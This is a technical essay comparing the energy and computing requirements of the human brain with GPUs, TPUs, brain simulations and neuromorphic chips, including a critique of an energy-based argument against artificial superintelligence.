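Nvidia also quotes 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s for Rubin, but this figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip can skip. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin does 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A 100-megawatt data centre can power 40,000 of these GPUs at 2,500 watts each, including each GPU's share of the power used by other equipment. Google gives only a relative figure for its TPUs, up to twice the work per watt of the previous generation.

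Even at 16-bit precision, one Nvidia Rubin GPU can do four times as much arithmetic per second as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain. But storing 59 terabytes, Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate for the brain's synapses, would take the memory of 205 Rubins, or about three of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, using half a megawatt. If Byrnes is right that a person's knowledge fits into 10 to 100 gigabytes, one Rubin has enough memory.

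The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company documents. Epoch estimates that at the end of October 2026 the site's computers could draw 1,246 megawatts, or about 1,680 with cooling, and had the computing power of 1.475 million H100s (Winer, 2026, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*). San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also estimates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

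Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts each H100 as about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so the site can do about 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second. That is as much arithmetic as about three million brains do by Carlsmith's central estimate, but only as much as about three do by the highest estimates, which are around 10^21 FLOP/s per brain.

### How a model produces a word

A language model splits its text into tokens, about two per word by Olin-Ammentorp's figure. It looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token and passes it through many layers in order. Each layer uses attention to mix in information from earlier tokens and multiplies the result by matrices of weights. The last layer gives every possible next token a score. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the model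 has to write its answer one token at a time.

Take a model with a trillion weights, a size that Nvidia uses in its own comparisons. At 4 bits per weight it fills 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least two Rubins. If the model uses every weight for every token, one step for one user takes:

reading the weights: 500 GB ÷ (2 × 19.2 TB/s) ≈ 13 milliseconds

arithmetic: 2 × 10^12 operations ÷ (2 × 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s) ≈ 0.03 milliseconds

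The arithmetic units sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and the user gets at most about 77 tokens a second. Spreading the model over a full rack of 72 GPUs would cut the reading time to about 0.4 milliseconds, but it would cut the arithmetic time in the same proportion, so the units would be idle for the same share of the time.

Chips that share a model also have to exchange results. Each chip multiplies the vector by its own part of a matrix, and the chips may then have to add up their partial results before the next layer can start. This happens at every layer, so small delays accumulate. In Google's older layout, 1,024 chips form an 8 × 8 × 16 grid whose edges wrap around, and a message between the most distant chips makes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The 8i instead groups its chips into densely connected boards and joins the groups through optical switches, which reduces the maximum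 to seven hops. It also has a separate circuit for adding up partial results, which Gupta and Mugazambi report cuts the on-chip delay of that step fivefold.

Many large models reduce the work per token with a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The chips then read and multiply fewer weights, but they must send data to one another because a token may need an expert on any chip. Google's new layout is meant to speed up this traffic.

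Chips have faster memory, called SRAM, next to their arithmetic units, but very little of it. SRAM uses six transistors per bit, and according to Olin-Ammentorp its cells have hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, so storing the trillion-weight model entirely in SRAM would take about 1,300 chips. Most accelerators therefore keep the weights in DRAM, which is denser but slower and sits on separate chips in the same package.

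*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) describes a widening gap: language models grow 240-fold every two years, while the memory on a chip only doubles. The memory figure still holds, since the H100 of 2022 had 80 gigabytes and Rubin has 288, but the figure for models does not. According to the paper, GPT-4 already had over a trillion weights in 2023, and the models Nvidia gives as examples of those in use in 2026 have at most two trillion.

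### Batching

In Olin-Ammentorp's model of batching, the energy per token is

E(b) = (mb + k) ÷ b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the weights once, and m is the energy that each request adds. The trillion-weight model gives a feel for the size of the effect. At 3.44 pJ per bit, the figure for recent stacked memory, loading its weights takes about 14 joules. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.14 joules at Rubin's peak efficiency. A token then takes about 14 joules for a single user, 1.5 joules in a batch of 10, and 0.3 joules in a batch of 100. Beyond a few hundred requests the saving is negligible.

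With about 450 requests in the batch, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and adding more requests only makes everyone wait longer. The same calculation gives about 480 for Google's training chip and 290 for the 8i. Google's engineers said they gave the 8i more memory because running a model takes more memory for each unit of arithmetic than training does, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

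Smaller batches give faster replies, but the cost per token rises steeply as the delay falls. Long conversations also limit batching, because each user's intermediate results grow with the text and take up memory and bandwidth that the weights also need. In a mixture-of-experts model, two requests can share a read of an expert's weights only if both need that expert. A robot that can't rely on a data centre has a batch size of one, because it has no other users' requests to combine with its own.

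### Energy per word

A brain that uses 20 watts while its owner speaks 200 words a minute spends

20 W × 60 s ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

Olin-Ammentorp compared the energy people use per word with that of 12 openly available language models. He took the models' energy per token on Nvidia H100 and B200 chips from a public benchmark, ML.Energy, and doubled it to get the energy per word. He assumed people speak at 100 to 300 words a minute, which gives 4 to 12 joules per word. The models used less energy per word than people, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

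He cautions that the models reached this efficiency only by serving many users at once, while a brain is efficient with a batch of one, and that the accelerators held far less information than the brain's synapses do. By the rough figures above, a trillion-weight model serving one person would use about 28 joules per word, several times what the person uses.

The energy figures also depend on what they include. The brain's 20 watts cover seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive as well as thinking, and Olin-Ammentorp includes these functions because a brain can't switch them off. Counting the whole body's 100 watts would raise the human figure to 30 joules. Cooling adds about a third to the power that the computers at Colossus 2 draw.

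A bigger problem is that spoken words are a poor measure of thought. A referee may spend a day on a manuscript and write 500 words. Recent AI models likewise reason at length before they answer, writing many tokens that the user may never see. Comparing energy per task is fairer. An hour of human thought uses 72,000 joules, enough to generate about 240,000 tokens at 0.3 joules per token. A model that uses fewer tokens than that to solve a problem that takes a person an hour uses less energy than the brain. But a long run that occupies a whole Rubin uses as much power as 125 brains.

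Nvidia's figures suggest that longer runs may cancel out much of the progress in hardware. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, use up to 15 times as many tokens as older applications. Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, in a test with the reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking. Both figures are best cases from the company selling the hardware, and even then the gain in efficiency would not quite offset the growth in token use.

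Olin-Ammentorp also compared single operations and found that most of the 170 accelerators he surveyed fell below 3.5 trillion operations per joule, the bottom of his range for the brain. He expected digital chips to close the gap within about a decade. Rubin may already have closed it. When memory supplies data fast enough for the chip to run at its peak, Rubin does 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at 2,500 watts. That equals 7 trillion synaptic operations per joule, twice the bottom of the brain's range and a fifth of the top.

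### Training and learning

Training a large AI model uses far more energy than educating a person. An H100 does at most 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, so the 6.3 × 10^24 operations that trained LLaMA-3 70B needed at least 1,250 megawatt-hours. Raising a person to the age of 25 takes 22 megawatt-hours, so that much energy would raise 57 people. Colossus 2 running at full power for a month would use enough energy to raise about 55,000 people, though several companies share the site and it may not spend the whole month on one model.

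A trained model can be copied, so the energy used to train it is spread across all its uses. Over 45 trillion tokens of use, LLaMA-3's training adds only 0.1 joules per token. Current training hardware can also hold very large systems. ServeTheHome reports that Google's largest group of directly connected 8t chips has 9,600 chips sharing 2 petabytes of memory. That is more than three times the upper estimate for the storage capacity of the brain's synapses.

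People keep learning as they work, and this difference is harder to remove. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, and it uses new information only while the text is in its input. The usual training method adjusts all the weights, using all the data. Brains update only the connections involved in an experience, and Olin-Ammentorp knows of no efficient way to update a large language model like this.

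Batching saves energy only if all users share the same weights. If each copy of the trillion-weight model changed its own weights as it learned, the chips would have to read 500 gigabytes separately for each user, and the energy per token would go back up to 14 joules. Small changes, stored separately from the shared weights, would avoid most of this extra energy use. Nobody knows whether small changes are enough for the kind of learning a new employee does in their first year.

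### What these systems can do

Some of the results are at the level of leading experts. Computer scientists had long assumed that certain basic problems could not be solved much faster than by known methods. One of these is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The known methods took roughly n² steps for n numbers. An internal Anthropic model proved that n^1.9992 steps are enough, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The saving is tiny in practice, but the proof refuted an assumption on which many other results depended.

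In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested research judgement by giving eight open-ended problems in AI research to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding program ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem.

The same kind of system still makes mistakes that people rarely make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The test somewhat exaggerates the weakness because its questions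 were drawn from ones that some model had already got wrong.

Silicon is therefore enough for a large share of the intellectual tasks people do, including some that few people can do. Whether it is enough for all of them depends on what causes the remaining failures. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text in Kelly and colleagues' test, so too little computation during answering is probably not the main cause of the failures with pictures. Better training might fix them on the same chips. Learning on the job is more clearly linked to hardware, because the chip must read separate weights for each copy of the model. This makes it more expensive but not impossible. A Rubin that served one learner at 2,500 watts would use 25 cents of electricity an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

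### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that present chips use too much energy for any machine to become far more intelligent than people. They estimate the power it would need as

E = E_brain × f × G × s

where E_brain is the power of a brain, which they take as 12 watts, f is how many times less efficient chips are than brains, G is the number of people the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them.

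Stiefel and Coggan base their value for f on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in cellular and molecular detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. At the same power per neuron, simulating the 10^11 neurons of a human brain would take 2.7 gigawatts, and far more at natural speed. They arrive at f = 2.7 × 10^14. For G, they suppose that 1 per cent of humanity spends a tenth of its time planning and coordinating what people do, the equivalent of 8 million brains working full time. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10^22 watts, about 65 billion times the 1.2 × 10^12 watts that American power stations can generate. Even their most optimistic case, a machine that has to surpass only one person and runs a thousand times more efficiently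 than the simulation, needs 10^13 watts.

The calculation has two numerical errors. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the simulation ran about 3 × 10^4 times slower than life, and the paper uses 3 × 10^5. It also uses a ratio of 9 × 10^8 between the power of the simulated and the real brain, where 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is only 2.3 × 10^8. With both corrected, the optimistic case becomes

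2.7 × 10^9 W × 28,800 × 3 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^11 W,

about a fifth of American capacity. That would be absurdly expensive, but it is no longer a hard limit.

The argument's main weakness is its choice of f. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's biology, but they insist that it must do about as much computation, which they measure by a simulation that includes the biology. Carlsmith's estimates leave out most of the biological detail. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 24 million brains would need about eight data centres like Colossus 2, which would together use 14 gigawatts, or about 1 per cent of American generating capacity. At 10^17 they would need slightly more than all of that capacity, and at 10^21 more than ten thousand times that capacity. Energy rules out their superintelligence on present chips only if the brain's computing is near the top of the estimated range.

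They do not accept language models as evidence against this because they think writing text and solving mazes fall short of the highest human abilities, which involve acting and adapting in the world. This argument was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it is harder to defend for systems that design experiments better than specialists do. The limitations of current robots still give it some support.

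### How much better silicon can get

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become before physics stops them. They divide the energy of an operation between switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Quantity | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Q, energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| N, transistors switched (or wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
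| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Repeatedly drawing random values from these ranges gave a geometric mean limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. If the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. GPU efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace it would reach the limit in about 21 years.

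By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a chip at this limit would do 70 to 700 times as many synaptic operations per joule as the brain. But Ho and colleagues mainly count the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching a 4-bit weight from today's stacked memory takes about 14 pJ, roughly 30,000 times the energy that such a chip would need for the multiplication and addition. Without better memory, most of the improvement would help only when the chip processes inputs in enormous batches.

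Other estimates leave less room for improvement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) estimates that conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten from its limits. Much of the disagreement could come from different assumptions about voltage and wire length. Some engineers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, and the industry's roadmap projects that transistor spacing will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Putting 0.5 volts, 190-nanometre wires, present capacitance and 300 wires per operation into the formula gives about 3.5 × 10^14 4-bit operations per joule, 16 times the H100's efficiency on the same scale.

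An estimate of the minimum energy per CMOS operation is of little use unless it specifies the number of bits. Katti and colleagues put the minimum at around 0.1 pJ per operation. One of their sources, Ho and colleagues, gives a limit about 500 times lower for 4-bit operations and 30 times lower for 16-bit ones. Rubin already uses 0.07 pJ per 4-bit operation at its peak.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* uses the 200-fold estimate for present technology and projects a total gain of about a millionfold if new devices approach the Landauer limit. Larger gains would require reversible computing.

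### Reversible logic

An ordinary AND gate discards information. If its output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output alone isn't enough to determine which. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which are unchanged. A long calculation with such gates leaves behind many intermediate bits. To clear them without erasing information, the machine copies out the answer and then runs the same steps backwards, which returns every other bit to its starting value.

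Reversible gates save energy only if the circuits also stop wasting the charge on their wires. An ordinary chip connects a wire directly to a fixed voltage, and this turns ½CV² into heat however well the wire conducts. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually instead. If the rise takes a time T, and the path has resistance R, the loss is roughly

(RC ÷ T) × CV²

as long as T is much longer than RC. When RC is 10 picoseconds, a rise lasting a nanosecond loses a fiftieth of the usual ½CV², and a rise ten times slower loses ten times less again. The power supply recovers the rest of the energy as the voltage falls. Ho and colleagues leave such circuits out of their limit and warn that they would require a substantial redesign, partly because signals have to stay in step.

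Reversible circuits use less energy but run more slowly, and Stiefel and Coggan doubt that they could be fast enough for a superintelligent machine. Many slow circuits can do the work of one fast one if the task divides easily, as matrix multiplication does, but buying more circuits can cost more than the electricity they save. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it about $3,000. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion when its computers could draw 946 megawatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of that power would cost about $4.1 billion, before cooling. Running circuits at a tenth of the speed would save most of the electricity cost, but matching the original output would take ten times as many circuits and multiply the purchase cost by ten.

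Slow, reversible circuits make more sense where heat limits how tightly a designer can pack them. Leakage was an obstacle to stacking many layers of transistors, but Ho and colleagues cite measurements of FinFETs, a newer upright design, that put leakage at only 0.01 watts for as many transistors as an H100 has. A thousand such layers would leak about 1.3 watts per square centimetre, which a fan could remove. Manufacturers would still have to find an affordable way to build a thousand layers of good transistors.

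## Brain simulations and neuromorphic chips

The designs of GPUs and TPUs take little from the brain beyond the idea of weighted connections. Some engineers copy the brain more closely, by simulating networks of brain-like neurons on ordinary supercomputers or by building neuromorphic chips, which keep memory beside each computing unit and usually communicate by spikes.

### What a whole-brain emulation needs

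A whole-brain emulation has to reproduce a brain's internal workings as well as its owner's behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation would contain the memory because it would include the connections that store it.

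The simplest neuron model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs while the total slowly drains away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Simulating one millisecond of its activity takes 4 to 40 operations, compared with about a thousand for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues use the integrate-and-fire model for their lower estimates. For a moderately detailed brain simulation, they divide each neuron into five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and include synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

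Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives a rule of thumb for fairly simple models: a neuron and its synapses need 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives these totals:

| Animal | Neurons | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^9 | 0.3 to 30 megabytes |
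| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 | 0.14 to 14 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 0.07 to 7 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 9 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^17 | 0.09 to 9 petabytes |

A laptop can run the worm or fly simulation. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues give narrower figures of about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes, covering both levels of detail. One Rubin GPU can compute much faster than that, but fitting the network in memory would take four to seven of them.

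Their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives much higher figures for arithmetic: 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for a mouse and about 10^19 for a human, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for the human. The likeliest explanation is that the two sets of figures assume different ways of running the simulation. The usual way is to update every neuron and every synapse at fixed time steps, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. If each update of a synapse takes ten operations, a human brain needs

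10^14 synapses × 10,000 steps per second × 10 operations = 10^19 FLOP/s.

That is 10,000 times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain at its tasks. Most of this computation is wasted, because a synapse that receives one spike a second has no new input in 9,999 of its 10,000 updates. An event-driven simulation computes a synapse's effect only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, which is about the gap between their two figures for the mouse.

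Simulating a human brain in moderate detail takes such a large cluster because of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing 1 to 3 petabytes would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. About 10,000 H100s could do 10^19 operations a second at their peak speed, but simulations run far below the peak because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. At a tenth of the peak, the simulation would need 100,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore compare the requirement to Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that the AI company xAI built in Memphis. Colossus was among the largest clusters in the world when they wrote. Colossus 2 now has almost fifteen times as much computing power.

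Supercomputers have improved unevenly for brain simulation, gaining speed much faster than memory. Japan's Earth Simulator did 41 trillion operations a second in 2004 and had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, an American machine completed twenty years later, is about 42,000 times as fast but has only 540 times the memory.

Even the moderately detailed emulation leaves out hormones, drifting chemical signals, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and lasting changes in synaptic strength. Without those changes, it couldn't form new memories, so it couldn't do a job that takes a week to learn, even if it reproduced a second of brain activity faithfully.

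### Human-scale simulations

The largest brain simulation so far has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran it on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using 18,432 nodes with 11.2 million processor cores. It sustained 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly 1 per cent of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The main obstacles were communication and memory. When a simulated neuron fires, the program has to notify every node that holds one of its targets. The average message was 357 bytes long, while network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent separately, the messages would have used about 4 per cent of the links' capacity, so Feng and colleagues bundled messages that were going the same way. They also used the fact that real axons delay signals, which means a spike that isn't due for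 another 75 time steps can travel while the processors do other work.

Like Eugene Izhikevich's earlier brain simulation, the simulation saved memory by not storing the synapses. A random-number generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same sequence, so the program could regenerate a neuron's connections each time that neuron fired. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22 per cent of the original. The method works only because the synapses never change. If the network learned, the program would have to store the changes to each synapse.

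An earlier simulation of 86 billion neurons, by Lu and colleagues at Fudan University, had 47.8 trillion synapses and used 14,012 GPUs. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. A simulation of the human cerebellum alone, with 68 billion neurons on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer, ran 578 times slower than real time. Small networks can run faster than real time. *Constructive community race* (2025) cites a special-purpose system by Kauth and colleagues that simulates a standard model of a patch of cortex at 20 times its natural speed. Scale is therefore a large part of the difficulty, since large simulations have to send spikes between machines across a building.

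None of the human-scale simulations thinks. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that Lu and colleagues based their model's wiring on a brain scan of one of the researchers. The scan was far too coarse to show single cells, so they had to guess which neurons connect. They adjusted the model until its activity resembled scans of a person looking at pictures, and its output then correlated moderately (0.66) with people's emotional ratings of the pictures. Feng and colleagues also derived their model's wiring from scans, and compared the firing patterns of a healthy brain with those of an epileptic one.

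More hardware would not fix this. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has, yet there is still no convincing simulation of a worm. Researchers have mapped all of the worm's connections, but they have never recorded more than about half of its neurons at once, and the wiring doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the others. They have had more success with the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of its brain from a complete wiring diagram, and the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which take part in feeding and grooming. It cannot reproduce flight, learning or courtship. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

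Simulating neurons in more detail also takes much more computing power. On Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer, a model of the mouse cortex with detailed neurons used 145,728 nodes for 9 million neurons, or 62 neurons per node. CerebroSim fits 4.7 million simple neurons on each of its newer and more powerful nodes. If intelligence depended on the extra detail, simulating a brain would be a hopeless route to human-level AI on present machines. Present machines are powerful enough if simple neurons suffice, but nobody knows how to set the connections between them.

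### How a neuromorphic chip works

A spiking neuron on a chip stores a number, V, which stands for the voltage across a cell's membrane. At each time step the chip shrinks V a little and adds the weights of the inputs that have just fired:

V ← λV + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here λ is slightly less than 1, and each s is 1 if that input fired and 0 if it didn't. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V goes back to zero.

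Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and two inputs with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 fire together. V rises to 0.8, which is below the threshold. Nothing arrives at the next step, and the first input fires again at the step after that. Without updating the neuron during the silent step, the chip can apply both steps of leakage at once, which gives 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648. Adding 0.5 brings V to 1.148, so the neuron fires. This shortcut works because the leak follows a simple formula. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons have no such formula, so a machine must keep updating them even when no input arrives.

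A spike travels across the chip as a short message containing little more than the address of the neuron that sent it. The receiving core looks up that address in its own small memory, finds the connection weights, and adds them to the target neurons. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester said in an interview that his group's machines put processors to sleep when no spikes are coming in (Scallan, 2026, *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*).

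Ordinary chips also use energy on the clock, a signal that reaches every part of the chip billions of times a second and charges its wires each time. Many neuromorphic chips have no global clock. Each circuit starts work when data arrive and signals the sender when it can take more. SpiNNaker, the Manchester group's design, has a clock in each processor core but none in the network that connects the cores. IBM's TrueNorth uses a slow tick, a thousand times a second, to synchronize its neurons.

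Keeping the weights in place saves more energy as the network grows. If each of N neurons connects to all the others, there are about N² weights. On a flat chip they cover an area whose sides grow in proportion to N, so carrying every weight to a distant processor takes energy proportional to N² × N = N³. If the weights stay where they are, only the N signals have to cross the chip, and the energy grows as N². Katti and colleagues give the same exponents and add that stacking the memory in layers might reduce the growth to N^1.5, if spikes are rare enough for the stack to stay cool. Brains save more energy by connecting each neuron to only a few thousand others, most of them nearby.

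### The chips compared

The table combines figures from Katti and colleagues with figures from the makers. The first five rows are single chips. Hala Point is a machine that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University announced in 2025, is the largest Chinese system of this kind and has 960 chips that the university designed.

| Chip or machine | Neurons | Synapses | Watts | Operations per second per watt |
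|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (IBM) | 1 million | 256 million | 0.065 | 0.4 trillion (synaptic) |
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | about 1 million | about 110 million | 2.26 | 15 trillion |
| SpiNNaker2 | set by software | set by software | 0.72 | 6.4 trillion |
| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg) | 512 | 131,000 | 5.6 | 0.009 trillion |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | none | room for 80 billion 8-bit weights | 700 | 5.65 trillion |
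| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 | 15 trillion |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 | not comparable |

SpiNNaker2 has no fixed number of neurons because it simulates them in software on small general-purpose processors. Its predecessor, a machine in Manchester with about a million cores, was designed to simulate up to a billion neurons in real time on about 100 kilowatts. A SpiNNaker2 machine began operating in Dresden in 2025. BrainScaleS-2 uses analog circuits that represent its neurons' voltages as actual voltages instead of numbers. It compares poorly in the table partly because it is a research chip made with much older technology. Its circuits also run about a thousand times faster than real neurons, which is useful for studying learning that would take an animal days.

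IBM's NorthPole chip, introduced in 2023, doesn't fit the table because it has no spiking neurons. It does ordinary neural-network arithmetic, but it has no separate memory chips and keeps all the weights in 224 megabytes of memory spread among its 256 cores.

Loihi 2 does 15 trillion operations per second per watt, less than three times the H100's 5.65 trillion. The H100 figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip can skip. Without them, it does about 2.8 trillion, which would put Loihi 2 ahead by a factor of five. But Intel measured the Loihi 2 figure on Hala Point, using a test network in which nine-tenths of the connections were missing and only about a tenth of the neurons were active at a time, so that figure probably also includes many skipped operations. TrueNorth's figure instead includes the additions that actual spikes cause.

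A fairer comparison asks how much energy each chip uses to get an answer from the same network. TrueNorth, at its best, uses 2.5 pJ for each spike that passes through a synapse. An H100 that is fully busy uses about 0.7 pJ for each multiplication and addition, but it has to do one for every connection. If each connection carries r spikes on average before the network gives its answer, TrueNorth uses less energy when

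r × 2.5 pJ < 0.7 pJ, or r < 0.28.

An H100 serving a single user also has to fetch each weight from memory, which takes about 28 pJ for 8 bits, so TrueNorth uses less energy as long as r is below about 11. Both limits are optimistic for TrueNorth, because the 2.5 pJ figure is for a very active network. For a typical network, IBM reported 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or about 22 pJ each, which lowers the limits to 0.03 and 1.3. Each operation takes more energy in a quieter network because the chip uses some power even when few neurons fire, and that power is spread over fewer spikes. TrueNorth dates from 2014, so a modern version would do better. By this calculation, spiking chips have an advantage when they serve one user at a time and their neurons seldom fire.

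Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain uses 0.03 to 0.3 pJ per synaptic operation, so TrueNorth at its best uses roughly 10 to 100 times as much. Each neuron has only 256 synapses in TrueNorth and about 110 in Hala Point, compared with a thousand or more in the brain. Matching 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would use 2 megawatts, a hundred thousand times as much power as a brain uses. That is less than the 9 to 26 megawatts that H100s would use to hold the emulation described above, although Hala Point's synapses are much simpler.

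### Language models on neuromorphic chips

Standard language models are a hard test for this hardware because they use nearly all their connections for every token. In 2024 Rathinakumar Appuswamy and colleagues at IBM ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, and each user got a new token in under a millisecond. NorthPole produced about 73 times as many tokens per joule as the GPU that responded fastest.

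The comparison favours NorthPole because a GPU has to use small batches to respond quickly. NorthPole used 0.024 joules per token, or about 8 pJ per weight. Under idealised assumptions, Rubin GPUs running a trillion-weight model with a batch of 100 would use 0.3 joules per token, or 0.3 pJ per weight. Real GPUs are much less efficient than this, and Rubin is a much newer chip than NorthPole, but most of NorthPole's advantage probably still disappears at larger batch sizes.

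Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model to Loihi 2 in 2025. It had 370 million weights, about 1/2,700 as many as a trillion-weight model. They restricted most of the weights to −1, 0 and 1, so that multiplying a matrix of these weights by a vector needs only additions and subtractions. They also replaced attention with a mechanism that carries a fixed amount of information from one token to the next, which suits Loihi 2 because its neurons keep their own state. Their early results suggested that the adapted model could run up to three times as fast as a standard language model on a small GPU made for robots, using half the energy.

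The biggest spiking language models run on GPUs. For *SpikingBrain* (2025), Yuqi Pan and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences converted existing models into versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, in which neurons pass on small whole numbers that can be sent as spikes. About 69 per cent of the signals were zero. The smaller model began answering a prompt of 4 million tokens more than 100 times as fast as the original because it used a form of attention that needs less computation, not because of the spikes. A neuromorphic chip that skipped all the zeros would reduce the work by a factor of about three at most. In the brain, by contrast, an average neuron fires in only a few of the thousand milliseconds in each second.

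Izhikevich proposed a more radical design in 2025 that replaces the multiplications with look-up tables. The order in which a group of spikes arrives selects a row of stored numbers, which the machine adds to its running total. Katti and colleagues report that this reduces computing resources 10,000-fold compared with ordinary networks. But a table needs a separate row for each pattern it distinguishes, so the design saves arithmetic by using more memory, which is what neuromorphic chips have least of. It would have to be demonstrated on a large model before it could change the outlook for the hardware.

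### Where the approach works, and where it doesn't

Spiking hardware is best suited to machines that have to watch the world continuously while little of it changes. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, describes event cameras, whose pixels report only when the light falling on them changes. Such a camera facing an empty corridor sends almost no data, so a spiking chip connected to it does very little work. An ordinary camera would send dozens of full pictures a second to a processor that analysed every one. Researchers have used an event camera and Intel's first Loihi chip to steer a small drone, and a SpiNNaker-based system to recognise routes through vegetation the way ants do. Robots also process inputs one at a time (a batch size of one), which is when GPUs are least efficient.

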